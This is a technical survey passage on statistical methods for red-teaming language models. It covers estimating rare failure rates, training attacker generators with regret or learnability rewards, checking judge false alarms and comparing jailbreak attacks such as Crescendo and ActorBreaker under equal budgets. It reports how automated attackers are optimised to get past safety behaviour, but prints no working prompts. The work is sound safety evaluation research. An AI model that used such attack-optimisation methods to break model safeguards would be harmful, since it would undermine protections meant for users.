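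### Measuring a very small p directly

Angell and colleagues can measure very small values of p without waiting for failures if the tester has access to the model's internal workings. They build a less safe version of the target, sample responses from it, and multiply each harmful response by the ratio of its probability under the target to its probability under the unsafe version. If a harmful response has probability 0.1 under the unsafe version and 0.0001 under the target, each occurrence counts as 0.001 of a failure. This technique, called importance sampling, gives an estimate of p that is right on average as long as the unsafe version can produce every harmful response that the target can.

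The method matched estimates from plain repeated sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and 500 responses were enough to estimate a p of about 0.0001. But in the main comparison, Angell and colleagues left out requests on which the target had not failed in 10,000 plain responses, because plain sampling gave no failure rate to compare with. The method's accuracy is therefore least certain for the requests that a tester most wants to tell apart from those with p = 0. The method also needs the model's weights, so an outside tester can't use it on a closed model.

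Their results also show that an estimate of zero can depend heavily on wording. For one request, the estimated p on Qwen2.5-7B was zero, but one paraphrase of it had an estimated p of 0.14. Even if one exact wording will practically never fail, the underlying request may not be safe.

### Forecasting failures on requests nobody has tested

ASR@N describes repeated attempts on a fixed list. In ordinary use, a model receives a stream of different requests, and the first serious failure is likely to come from the most vulnerable one. To forecast how vulnerable that request will be, Jones and colleagues estimate p for each request in a small sample, convert it to the score −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores. These scores often lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the share of requests that score higher. Extending the line from a sample of 1,000 requests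 gives an estimate of the highest p among 100,000.

Impossible items do little harm to this forecast. They never appear among the ten highest scores, so they affect it only through their share of the sample, which should be the same in later use.

For dangerous chemical and biological requests, forecasts of the highest p among 90,000 requests, extrapolated from 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which is quick to compute but leaves out other harmful answers. They also used the forecasts to divide a testing budget between an expensive request generator and a cheap one. The forecasts picked the better generator 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the generator that was better more often. When the two generators' results differed by more than a factor of 100,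 the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

The line's accuracy depends on how well the sample represents later use. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to real user requests marked as toxic and scored each by the probability that the response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models they tested. One cause they identify is a rare kind of request that appears in later use but not in the sample, which a line fitted to the sample's scores cannot account for. Their remedy is to retrain the model so that its highest scores follow the line, which developers can do but outside testers cannot.

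When the judge gives a graded score, a tester can work toward a rare failure in stages instead of extrapolating. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) start with random prompts, keep the fraction with the most severe responses, and generate variations whose responses are at least as severe. They repeat this until enough responses cross the threshold for a failure. If each of three stages keeps the worst tenth, the estimated probability of failure is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations and no access to the model's internals. But they tested it only for excessively long and repetitive responses, and their artificial prompts don't represent real use. It may work less well on harmful requests, because flat refusals all score about the same and so don't show which prompts are closer to causing a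 failure.

Developers can also forecast failures by replaying real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took earlier ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased model write the next response, and used the rate of bad responses as a forecast. After release, they measured the same 20 kinds of misbehavior in real traffic. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five, but one was 21 times too low, at 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses instead of 35.2. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how tools behaved, more than to changes in what users asked.

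## Generating new items that are neither trivial nor impossible

In a long test, once the tester has removed the broken items and recorded the failures, the target may almost never fail most of the remaining items. A second language model, the generator, can write new items. It can produce far more than the tester can try, so the tester needs a reward that steers the generator toward items worth trying.

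### Rewarding failures alone

Rewarding a generator for the target's failure probability p, the obvious choice, favours items that cannot be passed. These items have p = 1, the highest possible reward, and are easy to write, often by leaving out one necessary detail. In an ability test, a generator trained to maximise p will tend to drift toward unanswerable questions, ambiguous wording and questions whose right answers the grader rejects.

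*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) showed this drift with mazes. A generator placed the start, the goal and the walls, and a simulated agent learned to find its way. When the generator was rewarded only for the agent's failures, it built mazes with unreachable goals. In another experiment, the generator applied forces to the joints of a simulated hopping robot. Once the researchers stopped limiting those forces, the robot's score fell to zero and stayed there for the rest of training.

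Safety tests go wrong differently, because a careful judge gives no reward for an unanswerable request. The easy rewards come from judge errors and from requests that nobody should have forbidden. In *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained an attacker model with a reward that combined a classifier's toxicity score for the target's response with a measure of how natural the attacker's prompt was. They warn that with too much weight on toxicity, the attacker would probably produce unnatural text that happens to trigger the classifier. They also found that attackers trained by earlier methods often repeated a few similar prompts, much as bandit methods can collapse onto one kind of failure.

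### Regret

An item is more likely to be sound if some other solver can pass it. Regret, a term from decision theory, is the best achievable score minus the score actually achieved. Nobody knows the best achievable score on a newly written item, so Dennis and colleagues estimate it with a second solver, the reference:

regret = reference's score − target's score.

This reward for generators originated in their method, PAIRED, which trains the generator, the reference and the target together. The generator builds a maze, and the reference and the target each attempt it several times. The generator and the reference then receive the regret as their reward, and the target receives the negative of the regret.

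Three items show the difference from a reward for failures. The scores are pass rates, so the target's score is 1 − p.

| Item | Reference's score | Target's score | Reward for failures | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Trivial | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Useful | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

A reward for failures puts the impossible item first. Regret gives it nothing, because the reference can't pass it either.

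PAIRED's mazes became longer during training but remained solvable. On two hard mazes designed by people, agents trained with PAIRED reached the goal in 40% and 18% of trials. Agents trained against the failure-only generator reached it in 10% and 0% of trials, and agents trained on random mazes never reached it in either maze.

In PAIRED, the target keeps learning, so a maze it has mastered stops earning a reward and the generator has to build harder ones. A tester can't expect the same steady progress, because the target of a test usually stays fixed. The useful item in the table would earn 0.6 every time, and regret alone gives the generator no incentive to write anything else.

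### When the reference is misleading

A weak reference hides real failures. If both the target model and the reference score 0 on a hard but sound question, regret is 0 and the question looks impossible. This is most likely when the two models come from the same developer and share blind spots. A zero from the reference is therefore a reason to check the item, but doesn't prove that it is broken.

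Noise can make worthless items look useful. Dennis and colleagues estimate regret by subtracting the target's average score from the reference's best score over several attempts, which serves as an estimate of the best achievable score. This method works poorly when a solver can pass by guessing. Suppose a multiple-choice question has four options and makes no sense, so both models guess. The reference has a 90% chance of at least one correct guess in eight attempts, while the target averages 25%. The expected regret is 0.65, higher than for the useful item in the table. Using the average score for both models would make the expected regret zero.

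Averages are still noisy when each model makes only a few attempts. If both models pass each of 1,000 items half the time, and each makes four attempts per item, then on about four items the reference will pass every time and the target will fail every time. Rewarding a generator for these items would reinforce chance results, so the tester should score the best items again with fresh attempts before using them. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) did this in *No Regrets*. After finding the levels where agents performed worst, they ran the agents on those levels again and reported only the new results.

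If the reference has a search tool that the target lacks, or has memorised the answer, regret measures that difference in access as well as any weakness in the target. Ambiguous questions can also produce high regret. In the physics question that didn't fix a convention, a reference that always used the answer key's convention would score 1 and a target that always used the other would score 0. Regret would be at its maximum, although neither model had made a mistake.

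In a safety test, the worst reference model is one that refuses everything. It passes on every harmful request, so regret equals the target's p and the generator is again rewarded just for finding failures. A reference that also answers harmless requests is much more useful. If the generator writes a harmless request that the judge wrongly treats as forbidden, both models answer it, the judge marks both as failures, and regret is zero.

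Even when regret is measured accurately, a generator that seeks high regret can get stuck on items where the target can't reduce it. If a question depends on a file that only the reference can open, regret is 1 and no improvement in the target will lower it. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes how training stalls when the generator keeps choosing levels on which regret can't fall any further, even if the agent could still improve on others. A tester who sees a run of items with maximum regret should look for a shared cause before counting them as separate weaknesses.

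### Rewarding items the target sometimes fails

Another reward needs no reference:

p(1 − p).

The product p(1 − p), where p is the target's chance of passing an item, is zero when the target always passes or always fails, and highest, at 0.25, when p = 0.5. Rutherford and colleagues call it learnability, because p is the agent's chance of a success to learn from and 1 − p is how much it could still improve. The product is also the variance of a single attempt, which Neyman allocation is based on.

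They used it to choose training levels for agents in mazes and simulated robot navigation. By default, their method tries the current agent on 5,000 random levels and keeps the 1,000 with the highest p(1 − p). Half of each training batch comes from those levels and half from new random ones. This did better than the leading regret-based methods in all four of their settings.

That result doesn't count against regret itself, because the competing methods only estimated regret from the agent's own predictions of its score, without a separate reference. On 2,500 navigation levels, one common estimate did not correlate with p(1 − p) and correlated slightly with the agent's success rate, so it tended to favor levels the agent had already mastered. True regret worked well in the settings where the researchers could compute it.

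PAIRED's estimate equals the learnability score when the reference is a copy of the target and makes two attempts. The reference's chance of passing at least once is then 1 − p², and subtracting the target's average score, 1 − p, leaves p − p², which is p(1 − p).

With a stronger reference, they can disagree completely.

| Item | Reference's score | Target's score | Regret | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
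| Reference always passes, target always fails | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both guess between two readings of a question | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Target fails once in 1,000 attempts | 1 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The first item has the highest possible regret and zero learnability. Zero makes sense for training, since the target never succeeds and so has no successes to learn from. For testing, this may be the best item in the set, because the target consistently fails at something another model can do. A tester who rewards learnability, p(1 − p), would steer the generator away from the target's most reliable weaknesses.

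The second item is defective, yet p(1 − p) gives it the highest possible reward. Its regret is zero, but would have been positive if the reference had favored the answer key's reading.

Both rewards give almost no weight to the third item, although such items largely determine ASR@1000. A tester concerned with persistent attackers could compare each model's chance of having no failures in 1,000 attempts. If the reference never fails, regret on this item rises from 0.001 to 0.63. But scoring one item this way takes up to 1,000 attempts on each model, so it is practical only for a few promising items or when near misses can be used in place of failures.

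### Groups without a learning signal

Generators often learn by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many outputs and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. In GRPO, a common version, the model writes a group of G responses to one prompt, and each response's learning signal is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. For an attacker model, the prompt might be a harmful aim, and the responses would be G attempts to make the target help with it.

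If all G attempts have the same outcome, every score equals the average and the group gives no learning signal. For independent attempts that each succeed with probability p, the chance of this is

p^G + (1 − p)^G.

The table shows the chance for groups of eight, along with the average number of attempts needed to get one group with mixed results.

| p | Chance of no signal | Attempts per mixed group |
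|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 8 |
| 0.1 | 43% | 14 |
| 0.01 | 92% | 104 |
| 0.001 | 99.2% | 1,004 |

With G = 2, the chance of a mixed group is 2p(1 − p), so training in groups favors the same items of intermediate difficulty as the learnability reward.

A widely used remedy comes from *DAPO* (2025), a system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University for training models on mathematics. Its dynamic sampling discards every prompt whose responses are all right or all wrong, then draws more prompts until the batch is full. Each batch had 512 prompts with 16 responses each. Adding dynamic sampling, the last of several changes to the system, raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from 42% to 50%. The model also reached the same performance sooner than without it.

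Dynamic sampling removes empty groups from the training batch, but generating them still uses some of the tester's budget. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, recommends the method for mathematics while noting that discarded prompts still use computation. *DAPO* argues that the extra sampling need not slow training much, because a few very long responses often determine how long each step takes. That is less helpful to a tester whose budget is charged for every attempt on the target.

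When the success probability p is small, getting a mixed group, one with both successes and failures, takes about 1/p attempts, about as many as one success takes. Larger groups are mixed more often but use more attempts each. At p = 0.01, groups of 64 need about 135 attempts per mixed group, compared with 104 for groups of eight. If every aim in the pool has p = 0, the batch never fills, so dynamic sampling needs a cap.

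Filtering also changes which prompts the model learns from. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that with a fixed group size, hard prompts usually produce no successes and get discarded, which biases training toward a narrow band of medium difficulty. It adapts the amount of sampling to each prompt, so hard ones have a better chance of producing a training signal. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) finds that training on the hard prompts that survive the filter mostly pushes the model away from its wrong responses and makes too little use of the rare right one. It therefore gives the right response more weight.

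The evidence for filtering is mixed. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) tested dynamic sampling with groups of eight responses and concluded that it adds substantial computation without guaranteeing better results. The paper's explanation is less convincing than its experiment, because in its example the filter removes the correct responses to a prompt and keeps the worse ones, whereas DAPO's rule drops whole groups.

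Graded scores can guide an attacker even when none of its attempts causes a failure. *ToxiPrompt* (Lee and Lee, 2026) rewards an attacker according to how the most toxic of several responses compares with a threshold, which rises during training. The low threshold gives the attacker something to learn from early on, and the higher one later pushes it toward rarer failures. The full method scored 0.78 on a combined measure of toxicity and variety, while the best of the four other methods scored 0.68. This comparison is between whole methods, so it doesn't show how much the rising threshold helped.

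A group of eight attempts without a failure may be useless for training, but it is still evidence about p. A tester who deletes such groups will overestimate how often the attack works.

### Writing items at a chosen difficulty

The tester would discard fewer items if the generator could write them at a requested difficulty. GETA (2024) was an early attempt to do this for tests of social bias, ethics and toxicity. In *Raising the Bar*, Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2025) built GETA on item response theory and matched the difficulty of new items to each model's estimated ability.

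They first trained a generator, based on Llama-3-8B, to write items from two numbers, a difficulty and a discrimination. The training data were 15,000 items from 12 existing datasets. The test starts with 50 items of medium difficulty and then runs for ten rounds:

1. Estimate each model's ability from its results so far.
2. Generate 100 items per model at that difficulty.
3. Have all eight models in the study answer every new item four times, and estimate the items' actual difficulty from the results.
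4. Use the ten items closest to the requested difficulty to update the model's ability.
5. Add items that missed by a wide margin to the generator's training data, labelled with their actual difficulty.

Step 5 reuses generated items that missed the requested difficulty, since an item that turned out harder is still a good example of a harder item.

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether ordinary models could hit a requested difficulty without this training. For social bias, each of four generators wrote 20 items at each of 25 difficulty levels, and the three untrained ones had ten examples to work from. Two target models then answered every item ten times. The table shows the correlation between the requested difficulty and the share of items with at least one biased response (ASR@10).

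| Generator | GPT-3.5-Turbo as target | Gemini-1.0-Pro as target |
|---|---|---|
| GETA's trained generator | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Llama-3-8B, prompted | 0.11 | −0.08 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | −0.15 | 0.11 |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro, prompted | −0.44 | −0.12 |

The prompted models had essentially no control over difficulty, and the items Gemini intended to be harder tended to be easier for GPT-3.5-Turbo. These models are now old, and ten examples give a model little information for learning a numerical scale. The trained generator also had an advantage, because its difficulty scale came partly from the responses of the two target models. So the experiment doesn't show that current models would fail. But newer models still rate the difficulty of exam questions poorly, so a tester should measure the difficulty of generated items before relying on a prompt that asks for "hard" ones.

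An item can have the right difficulty and still be invalid. One GETA item describes a man waking up in hospital after a car accident with "a lot of" something on him. The model must fill two blanks with either "injuries" and "immigrant" or "health" and "US-born". The judge counts either choice as biased, but only "injuries" makes sense in the first blank. GPT-4 failed this item on all four attempts, perhaps because it was just completing the sentence. GETA rated the item as difficult, and its method has no way to distinguish a hard item from a badly written one.

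The method also uses far more responses than the roughly 150 items that determine each model's score would suggest. In each of ten rounds, it generates 100 items for each of eight models, and every model answers every item four times, for a total of 256,000 responses per test.

New items did not always improve the results either. The researchers measured how well GETA's scores agreed with safety leaderboards and other tests, on a scale from 0 to 1, then repeated the comparison using items from a fixed pool. The generator raised agreement for social bias from 0.82 to 0.92. Agreement was slightly lower with the generator for ethics (0.89, compared with 0.91 without it) and toxicity (0.82, compared with 0.85). GETA's clearest contribution is therefore its control over difficulty, though like other adaptive tests it is better suited to ranking models than to finding rare failures.

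### Changing the target so that old failures stop paying

When the target model stays fixed, an attacker model keeps getting rewarded for finding the same weakness. In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) address this by retraining the target during the search. The attacker writes prompts, and a toxicity classifier scores the target's responses. At regular intervals, the researchers collect the successful prompts, have the target write refusals to them, and train the target on those refusals. Similar prompts then receive little reward, so the attacker has to find other kinds.

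They also reset the attacker to its original state after each repair and cleared its memory of past prompts, because otherwise it could keep producing the kind of prompt it had specialised in. The search ran for five rounds, after which the variety of prompts stopped increasing. A final attacker then learned from the successful prompts of all the rounds.

The baseline was the method of Lee and colleagues, which already encourages variety by training the attacker to produce prompts in proportion to their reward. Both methods used the same number of reward queries. The researchers then trained one copy of the target on prompts from each method and attacked each copy with prompts from the other:

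- Prompts from Active Attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time against the copy trained on baseline prompts.
- Baseline prompts succeeded 0.07% of the time against the copy trained on Active Attacks prompts.

The abstract of *Active Attacks* (ICML 2026) reports an improvement from 0.07% to 31.28%, a more than 400-fold increase. These rates show that Active Attacks found many weaknesses that the baseline missed, and that the baseline found almost none that Active Attacks missed. No single target became 400 times easier to break, because the two rates come from different attackers against differently trained targets.

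For a target with 1.5 billion parameters, the repairs added 1 hour 18 minutes, or 5.76%, to about 22.5 hours of training. The method also produced better training data for defence. Targets trained on its prompts resisted 99.7% of attacks, compared with 91.0% for those trained on the baseline's prompts and 39.6% for those with no extra training. These figures are averages over four small targets and prompts from all the attack methods.

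Yun and colleagues used the same classifier, Llama Guard 2, to reward the attacker and to measure the final results in these comparisons, so its errors could affect both. Two of the three example prompts they print from one search also look mild. They ask whether it is wrong to want to hurt people or to dislike someone of another race, and a model could answer either harmlessly. The repaired target kept its scores on six tests of knowledge and reasoning, but those tests don't measure whether it had started to refuse harmless requests.

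The repaired copy is a tool for finding prompts and is no longer the model under test, so a tester who finds a prompt that causes a failure in the fifth round has to try it on the original model before reporting it. The method also requires permission to train the target, which outside testers rarely have for closed models.

Testers can reduce the reward for prompts that resemble earlier successes, but the results depend on how they measure resemblance. Yun and colleagues found that prompts that looked varied by text similarity could still fall into only a few categories of harm. They therefore also compared the prompts' categories, and a tester could use those categories to decide when to reduce the reward.

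## Checking the failures found and reporting rates after uneven testing

The more attempts a tester makes on an item, the more likely the judge is to flag a safe response by mistake. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe responses as failures. On an item that cannot fail, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.99^50, or 39.5%. The earlier list of 100 items had 60 such items, so a tester who made 50 attempts on each would wrongly report about 24 of them as failures.

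False alarms also affect the other 40 items. If testing stops at the first flag, false alarms on safe responses will end the testing of some items that can fail. The tester would expect about 62 flagged items in total, but only about 34 of them would be flagged for a real failure. A perfect judge would have found real failures in about 38 items.

The more attempts each item gets, the more accurate the judge has to be. To limit false failures to 5% of the items that cannot fail, the judge can wrongly flag about one safe response in 1,000 if the cap is 50 attempts per item, but only about one in 20,000 if the cap is 1,000.

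### Rules that follow false alarms

A discovery rule drops an item after its first flag, so a false alarm ends testing of that item early. False alarms do more damage when a rule returns to what has worked before, as bandit methods do with attack types. Suppose attack X causes a real failure on 2% of attempts, and the judge also flags 1% of the safe responses. Attack Y never causes a real failure, but it makes the target produce garbled text, and the judge flags 5% of that. After 1,000 attempts with each, X has about 30 flags and Y has 50. Thompson sampling would then send nearly all further attempts to Y. More data would only increase Y's share, because the record doesn't distinguish false alarms from real failures.

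Nguyen and colleagues compared eight attacks on three small open models and found that the ranking of one attack, based on translation, depended on the judge. One judge counted any response without a standard refusal phrase as a failure, and it ranked the translation attack first, with success on 96.0% of requests. An AI judge that looked for specific and convincing content ranked the same attack last, at 2.7%. In 31 of the 50 responses they reviewed from one model, the model had only translated the request back into English. A scheduler using the first judge would have started with this attack.

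### What confirmation costs

On the 100-item list, checking every flagged response and resuming the run after each false alarm means reading about 73 responses, which takes a person about six hours at five minutes each. The tester also makes about 700 more attempts than with the unchecked judge, because false alarms no longer end runs early. If the reader makes no mistakes, checking removes the roughly 28 false findings and recovers the roughly four real ones that were lost.

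A second automated judge takes less time, but its value depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. If it also flags 1% of safe responses, and its errors are unrelated to the first judge's, the expected number of false failures among the 60 items falls from 24 to 0.3. If it flags half of the first judge's false alarms, about 13 remain.

Repeating the attempt is a poor check on a rare failure. If an item fails with probability p = 0.05 on each attempt, ten more attempts produce another failure only 40% of the time, so a tester who required a second failure would discard most of the real failures on such items. Repeats are useful for estimating p once someone has confirmed that the first failure was real.

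### Nineteen failures out of 312

In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) measured how many automatically flagged failures were real. They started with 97 harmful requests, used software to produce 1,836 reworded versions, and sent all of them to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Three automated judges voted on each response. In 312 cases, the majority judged that the model had refused the original request but complied with a reworded one. Three researchers then reviewed all 312.

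| What the researchers concluded | Cases |
|---|---|
| The rewording had removed the harmful intent | 159 |
| The model had not really complied | 94 |
| The failure was real | 19 |
| They could not settle the case | 40 |

Only 6.1% of the candidates survived. Even if all 40 unsettled cases were real failures, the share would be 19%.

About half of the candidate failures were invalid because of the item, regardless of the judges' verdicts. A model does nothing wrong by answering a request that is no longer harmful. In a separate sample of 150 reworded requests, 89% had kept their harmful intent, but only 28% of the flagged requests had. Searching for failures had concentrated the faulty items among those flagged, as it did in the physics audit. A spot check of the whole item set therefore can't guarantee that the flagged items are valid.

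Rerunning the prompts did not expose the errors either. Moshood and colleagues ran each of the 312 prompts four more times, and the judges labelled about 80% of the new responses as compliance. The same prompts kept producing false alarms, so the errors were far from independent, unlike the 1% errors in the example above.

The 19 real failures still mattered, because they contradicted six of the nine published safety claims that the test could check. The human verdicts were imperfect, though, since the three reviewers' agreement was 0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The reviewers also read only flagged cases, so the study does not show how many failures the judges missed.

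### Judges that agree and are wrong

A confirming judge sees only responses that another judge has already flagged, and these are much harder to assess than a random mix. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on this kind of material. The researchers ran five attack methods, including plain requests, on four open models. They kept responses that one automated judge had flagged as harmful, and people labelled 6,642 of them. Only 1,437, or 22%, were harmful by the human labels. (The paper prints this share as 78%, which contradicts its own counts.)

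Four other automated judges then assessed a sample that was half harmful and half harmless, and did little better than chance. For some requests, they agreed almost unanimously and were still usually wrong. A tester therefore can't assume that a second automated judge will remove most false alarms. These judges may do better on ordinary responses, since the first judge had already removed the obvious refusals from this sample.

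The errors changed which attack looked strongest. In one comparison, an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flags that were real. This correction lowers the rate too much when an item has several flags, because only one of them has to be real. If 22% of flags are real and flags are independent, an item with five flags has a 71% chance of at least one real failure. Flags on the same item probably share a cause, so the true chance may be lower, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* sensibly recommends collecting several flagged responses per item instead of stopping at the first.

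Disagreement between judges doesn't always affect the result. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) used three leading models to judge 15 conversations on a five-point scale. Their scores differed mostly on whether a refusal was flat or softened, which doesn't change the count of failures. All four conversations that counted as failures received unanimous verdicts. This is reassuring evidence that the judges were consistent, but four unanimous verdicts are little evidence that they were accurate.

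### Measuring the judge's errors

Checking a random sample of the responses the judge marked safe gives a rough estimate of how many failures it missed. If people read 350 of 3,500 such responses, or one in ten, and find two failures, the judge probably missed about 20 in total.

These readings also allow a correction to the average failure rate. If the judge catches a share s of real failures and wrongly flags a share f of safe responses, then

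share flagged = s × true rate + f × (1 − true rate),

which gives

true rate = (share flagged − f) / (s − f).

If the judge flags 3% of responses, catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 1% of safe responses, the true failure rate is about 2.2%. This correction becomes very unreliable when the share of responses flagged is close to the rate at which the judge wrongly flags safe ones. It applies to single attempts and can't be used directly on ASR@50, because the judge's errors accumulate over the repeated attempts on each item.

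The error rates should be measured on responses from the same target and attack as the test, because both affect how hard responses are to judge. By the rule of three, a tester would have to check about 3,000 safe responses and find no false alarms to be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate f is below 0.1%. Checking every flagged item is usually less work.

### Why the searched items give the wrong rate

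Even with a perfect judge, the share of attempts that failed is not the failure rate for the original pool if the tester searched some items harder than others.

Suppose a pool has 1,000 harmful requests. Early results suggest that 100 of them are promising, and these have an average failure probability p of 0.30. The other 900 have an average p of 0.01. A tester with 500 attempts makes 400 on the promising requests and 100 on the rest, and finds about 121 failures. The failure rate in these attempts is 24.2%, about six times the 3.9% average for the whole pool.

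Inverse-probability weighting corrects for the uneven choice, provided that the tester chose requests by random draws and recorded the chances. Here each draw has an 80% chance of coming from the promising group, so each promising request has a chance of 0.008 and each of the others has about 0.00022. An even draw would give every request 0.001. The weight of a result is the even chance divided by the actual chance, which is 0.125 for a promising request and 4.5 for any other. The expected 120 failures in the first group and one in the second then give

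(120 × 0.125 + 1 × 4.5) / 500 = 3.9%.

The weights serve the same purpose as those in the stopping rules, where the random choice was whether to run or continue an item. The table shows how the split affects the results.

| Share of attempts on the promising 100 | Expected failures | Unweighted rate | Typical error of weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (even testing) | 19.5 | 3.9% | 0.9 points |
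| 34% (Neyman allocation) | 54 | 10.8% | 0.6 points |
| 80% | 121 | 24.2% | 0.9 points |
| 100% | 150 | 30% | No valid estimate |

With 80% of attempts on the promising requests, the tester finds six times as many failures as with even testing and estimates the pool's rate about as precisely. But the estimate depends heavily on a few results. It falls to 3.0% if the 100 attempts on the other requests happen to produce no failures, and rises to 4.8% if they produce two.

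### An item with no chance of testing

The last row of the table has no estimate because weighting would mean dividing by zero. The promising requests contribute 3 percentage points to the pool's average. The other 900 could contribute anything from 0 to 90 points, so the average could be anywhere from 3% to 93%. More data on the promising requests won't narrow that range. The tester needs either some results from the other 900 or an assumption about them.

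The same gap appears when a filter has removed items without setting aside a random sample. Testers can also create it unintentionally by using the greedy rule, which always chooses the item with the highest expected p and so gives every other item no chance of selection at that step. Thompson sampling chooses at random, but the tester has to calculate each item's chance of selection before seeing the result, and some chances may be tiny.

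Drawing 5% of attempts evenly from the whole pool prevents both problems. Every item then has at least a twentieth of the chance it would have under even sampling, so no weight can exceed 20. The tester finds slightly fewer failures, but this seems worthwhile whenever they intend to publish a rate.

### Active testing

Active testing chooses test items so that a few results give a precise estimate, then weights those results to correct for how the items were chosen. Jannik Kossen and colleagues introduced the method under that name in *Active Testing* (2021) to evaluate machine-learning models when test labels are expensive.

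Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, combine weights with predictions. They estimate how many questions in a fixed list a model answers correctly, but the arithmetic is the same for failures. Each item has a predicted chance of failure. For each result, the method calculates

average prediction + (result − prediction) / (number of items × chance of selection),

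where the result is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The final estimate is the average of these values.

Suppose there are 1,000 items with an average prediction of 0.05. The method selects an item with a prediction of 0.2, which had a 0.004 chance of selection. If the item fails, the value is 0.05 + 0.8/4 = 0.25. If it doesn't, the value is 0.05 − 0.2/4 = 0.

On average, the corrections equal the predictions' average error. So, as with PROBE's feedback, bad predictions make the estimate noisier but don't bias it, as long as every item has some chance of being selected.

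Wu and colleagues base their predictions on how earlier models answered the same questions. They first favor the questions that are most informative about the new model, then move toward Neyman allocation. By default, they spread 5% of the selection probability evenly over all questions.

Tests of the method covered 2,200 models and two collections of about 12,000 and 9,500 questions. With full records from 2,200 earlier models, it was as precise as random selection while using a fifth to a quarter as many questions. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true score close to 95% of the time. With only 0.1% of those records, the gain over random selection was small and disappeared at the largest budgets.

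That dependence on past results limits the method's value for a new attack. Wu and colleagues say it can't be expected to beat random selection without earlier results or other useful information. The guarantee also holds only approximately, and only for large samples. A simple bound that is valid at any sample size gave an interval of ±1.57 after 1,200 questions, for a score that can only lie between 0 and 1. The method's interval also accounts only for sampling error, so if the judge is wrong 5% of the time, a narrow interval can be centered on the wrong rate.

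A tester who wants ASR@50 for a pool could treat each run of up to 50 attempts as one result. The tester would then have to apply the weights to runs and consider how much of the budget each run uses when choosing items.

### Checking the estimate while testing continues

An ordinary 95% interval assumes that the tester fixed the number of attempts beforehand. If the tester checks the interval after every result and stops when it seems favourable, the chance of error is higher than 5%. A confidence sequence lets the tester stop at any time without raising the chance of error above 5%, because there is a 95% chance that all its intervals contain the true rate.

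*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds such sequences on the approach of Wu and colleagues. *CELEUS* (2026) also allows testing to stop as soon as the estimate is precise enough, but its selection rules need the target's responses to every item in advance. It therefore reduces the number of correct labels the tester has to obtain, but not the number of responses. This makes it much less useful when most of the budget goes on the attempts themselves than when human judging is the main expense.

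### Comparing models that received different effort

A comparison is easiest to interpret when both models are tested with the same items, attack, judge and number of attempts. If one model received 50 attempts per item and the other only ten, the tester can often correct the comparison by counting only the first ten recorded attempts on each item. Testing on some items may have stopped before the tenth attempt without a failure. Those items are censored, and counting them as safe would favor the model with the shorter runs.

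*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing two models question by question instead of only by their overall scores. This removes much of the noise, because both models tend to fail the same items. Suppose each model fails about 30% of 200 items. The typical error of the difference between their failure rates would be 4.6 percentage points if their results were uncorrelated, but 2.9 points if the correlation were 0.6.

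The tester should count only attempts that reached the target. In Owiredu-Ashley's study, the attacker model sometimes refused to write an attack, which used up a turn without testing the target. All three refusals came in conversations with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so that model looked slightly more resistant than it was. The effect can be much larger, since GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks in preliminary tests.

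Allowing two attacks the same number of responses doesn't guarantee them an equal chance to succeed either. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks, DeepInception and rewriting, on the model Vicuna. Under the original settings, rewriting succeeded on 64% of requests and DeepInception on 32%. When both could use at most five responses, DeepInception rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%. But the change also reduced rewriting from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses can't explain the whole reversal. Reporting results at several budgets would allow a fairer comparison than either setting alone.

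### Equal budgets and equal judges

*MT-JailBench* varies the budget and the judge separately for five conversational attacks. The table shows the percentage of 159 harmful requests on which each attack succeeded against GPT-4o. For the budget, "own" means the attack's original settings, with up to 50 interactions, and "equal" means at most ten interactions for every attack. For the judge, "own" means the attack's original judge, and "all" means that three judges had to agree.

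| Attack | Own budget, own judge | Equal budget, own judge | Own budget, all judges | Equal budget, all judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoA | 92.5 | 80.5 | 49.1 | 44.7 |
| XTeaming | 87.9 | 71.7 | 72.6 | 59.8 |
| FITD | 86.8 | 79.3 | 17.6 | 17.6 |
| Crescendo | 74.2 | 79.3 | 64.8 | 67.3 |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8 | 30.8 | 43.4 | 19.5 |

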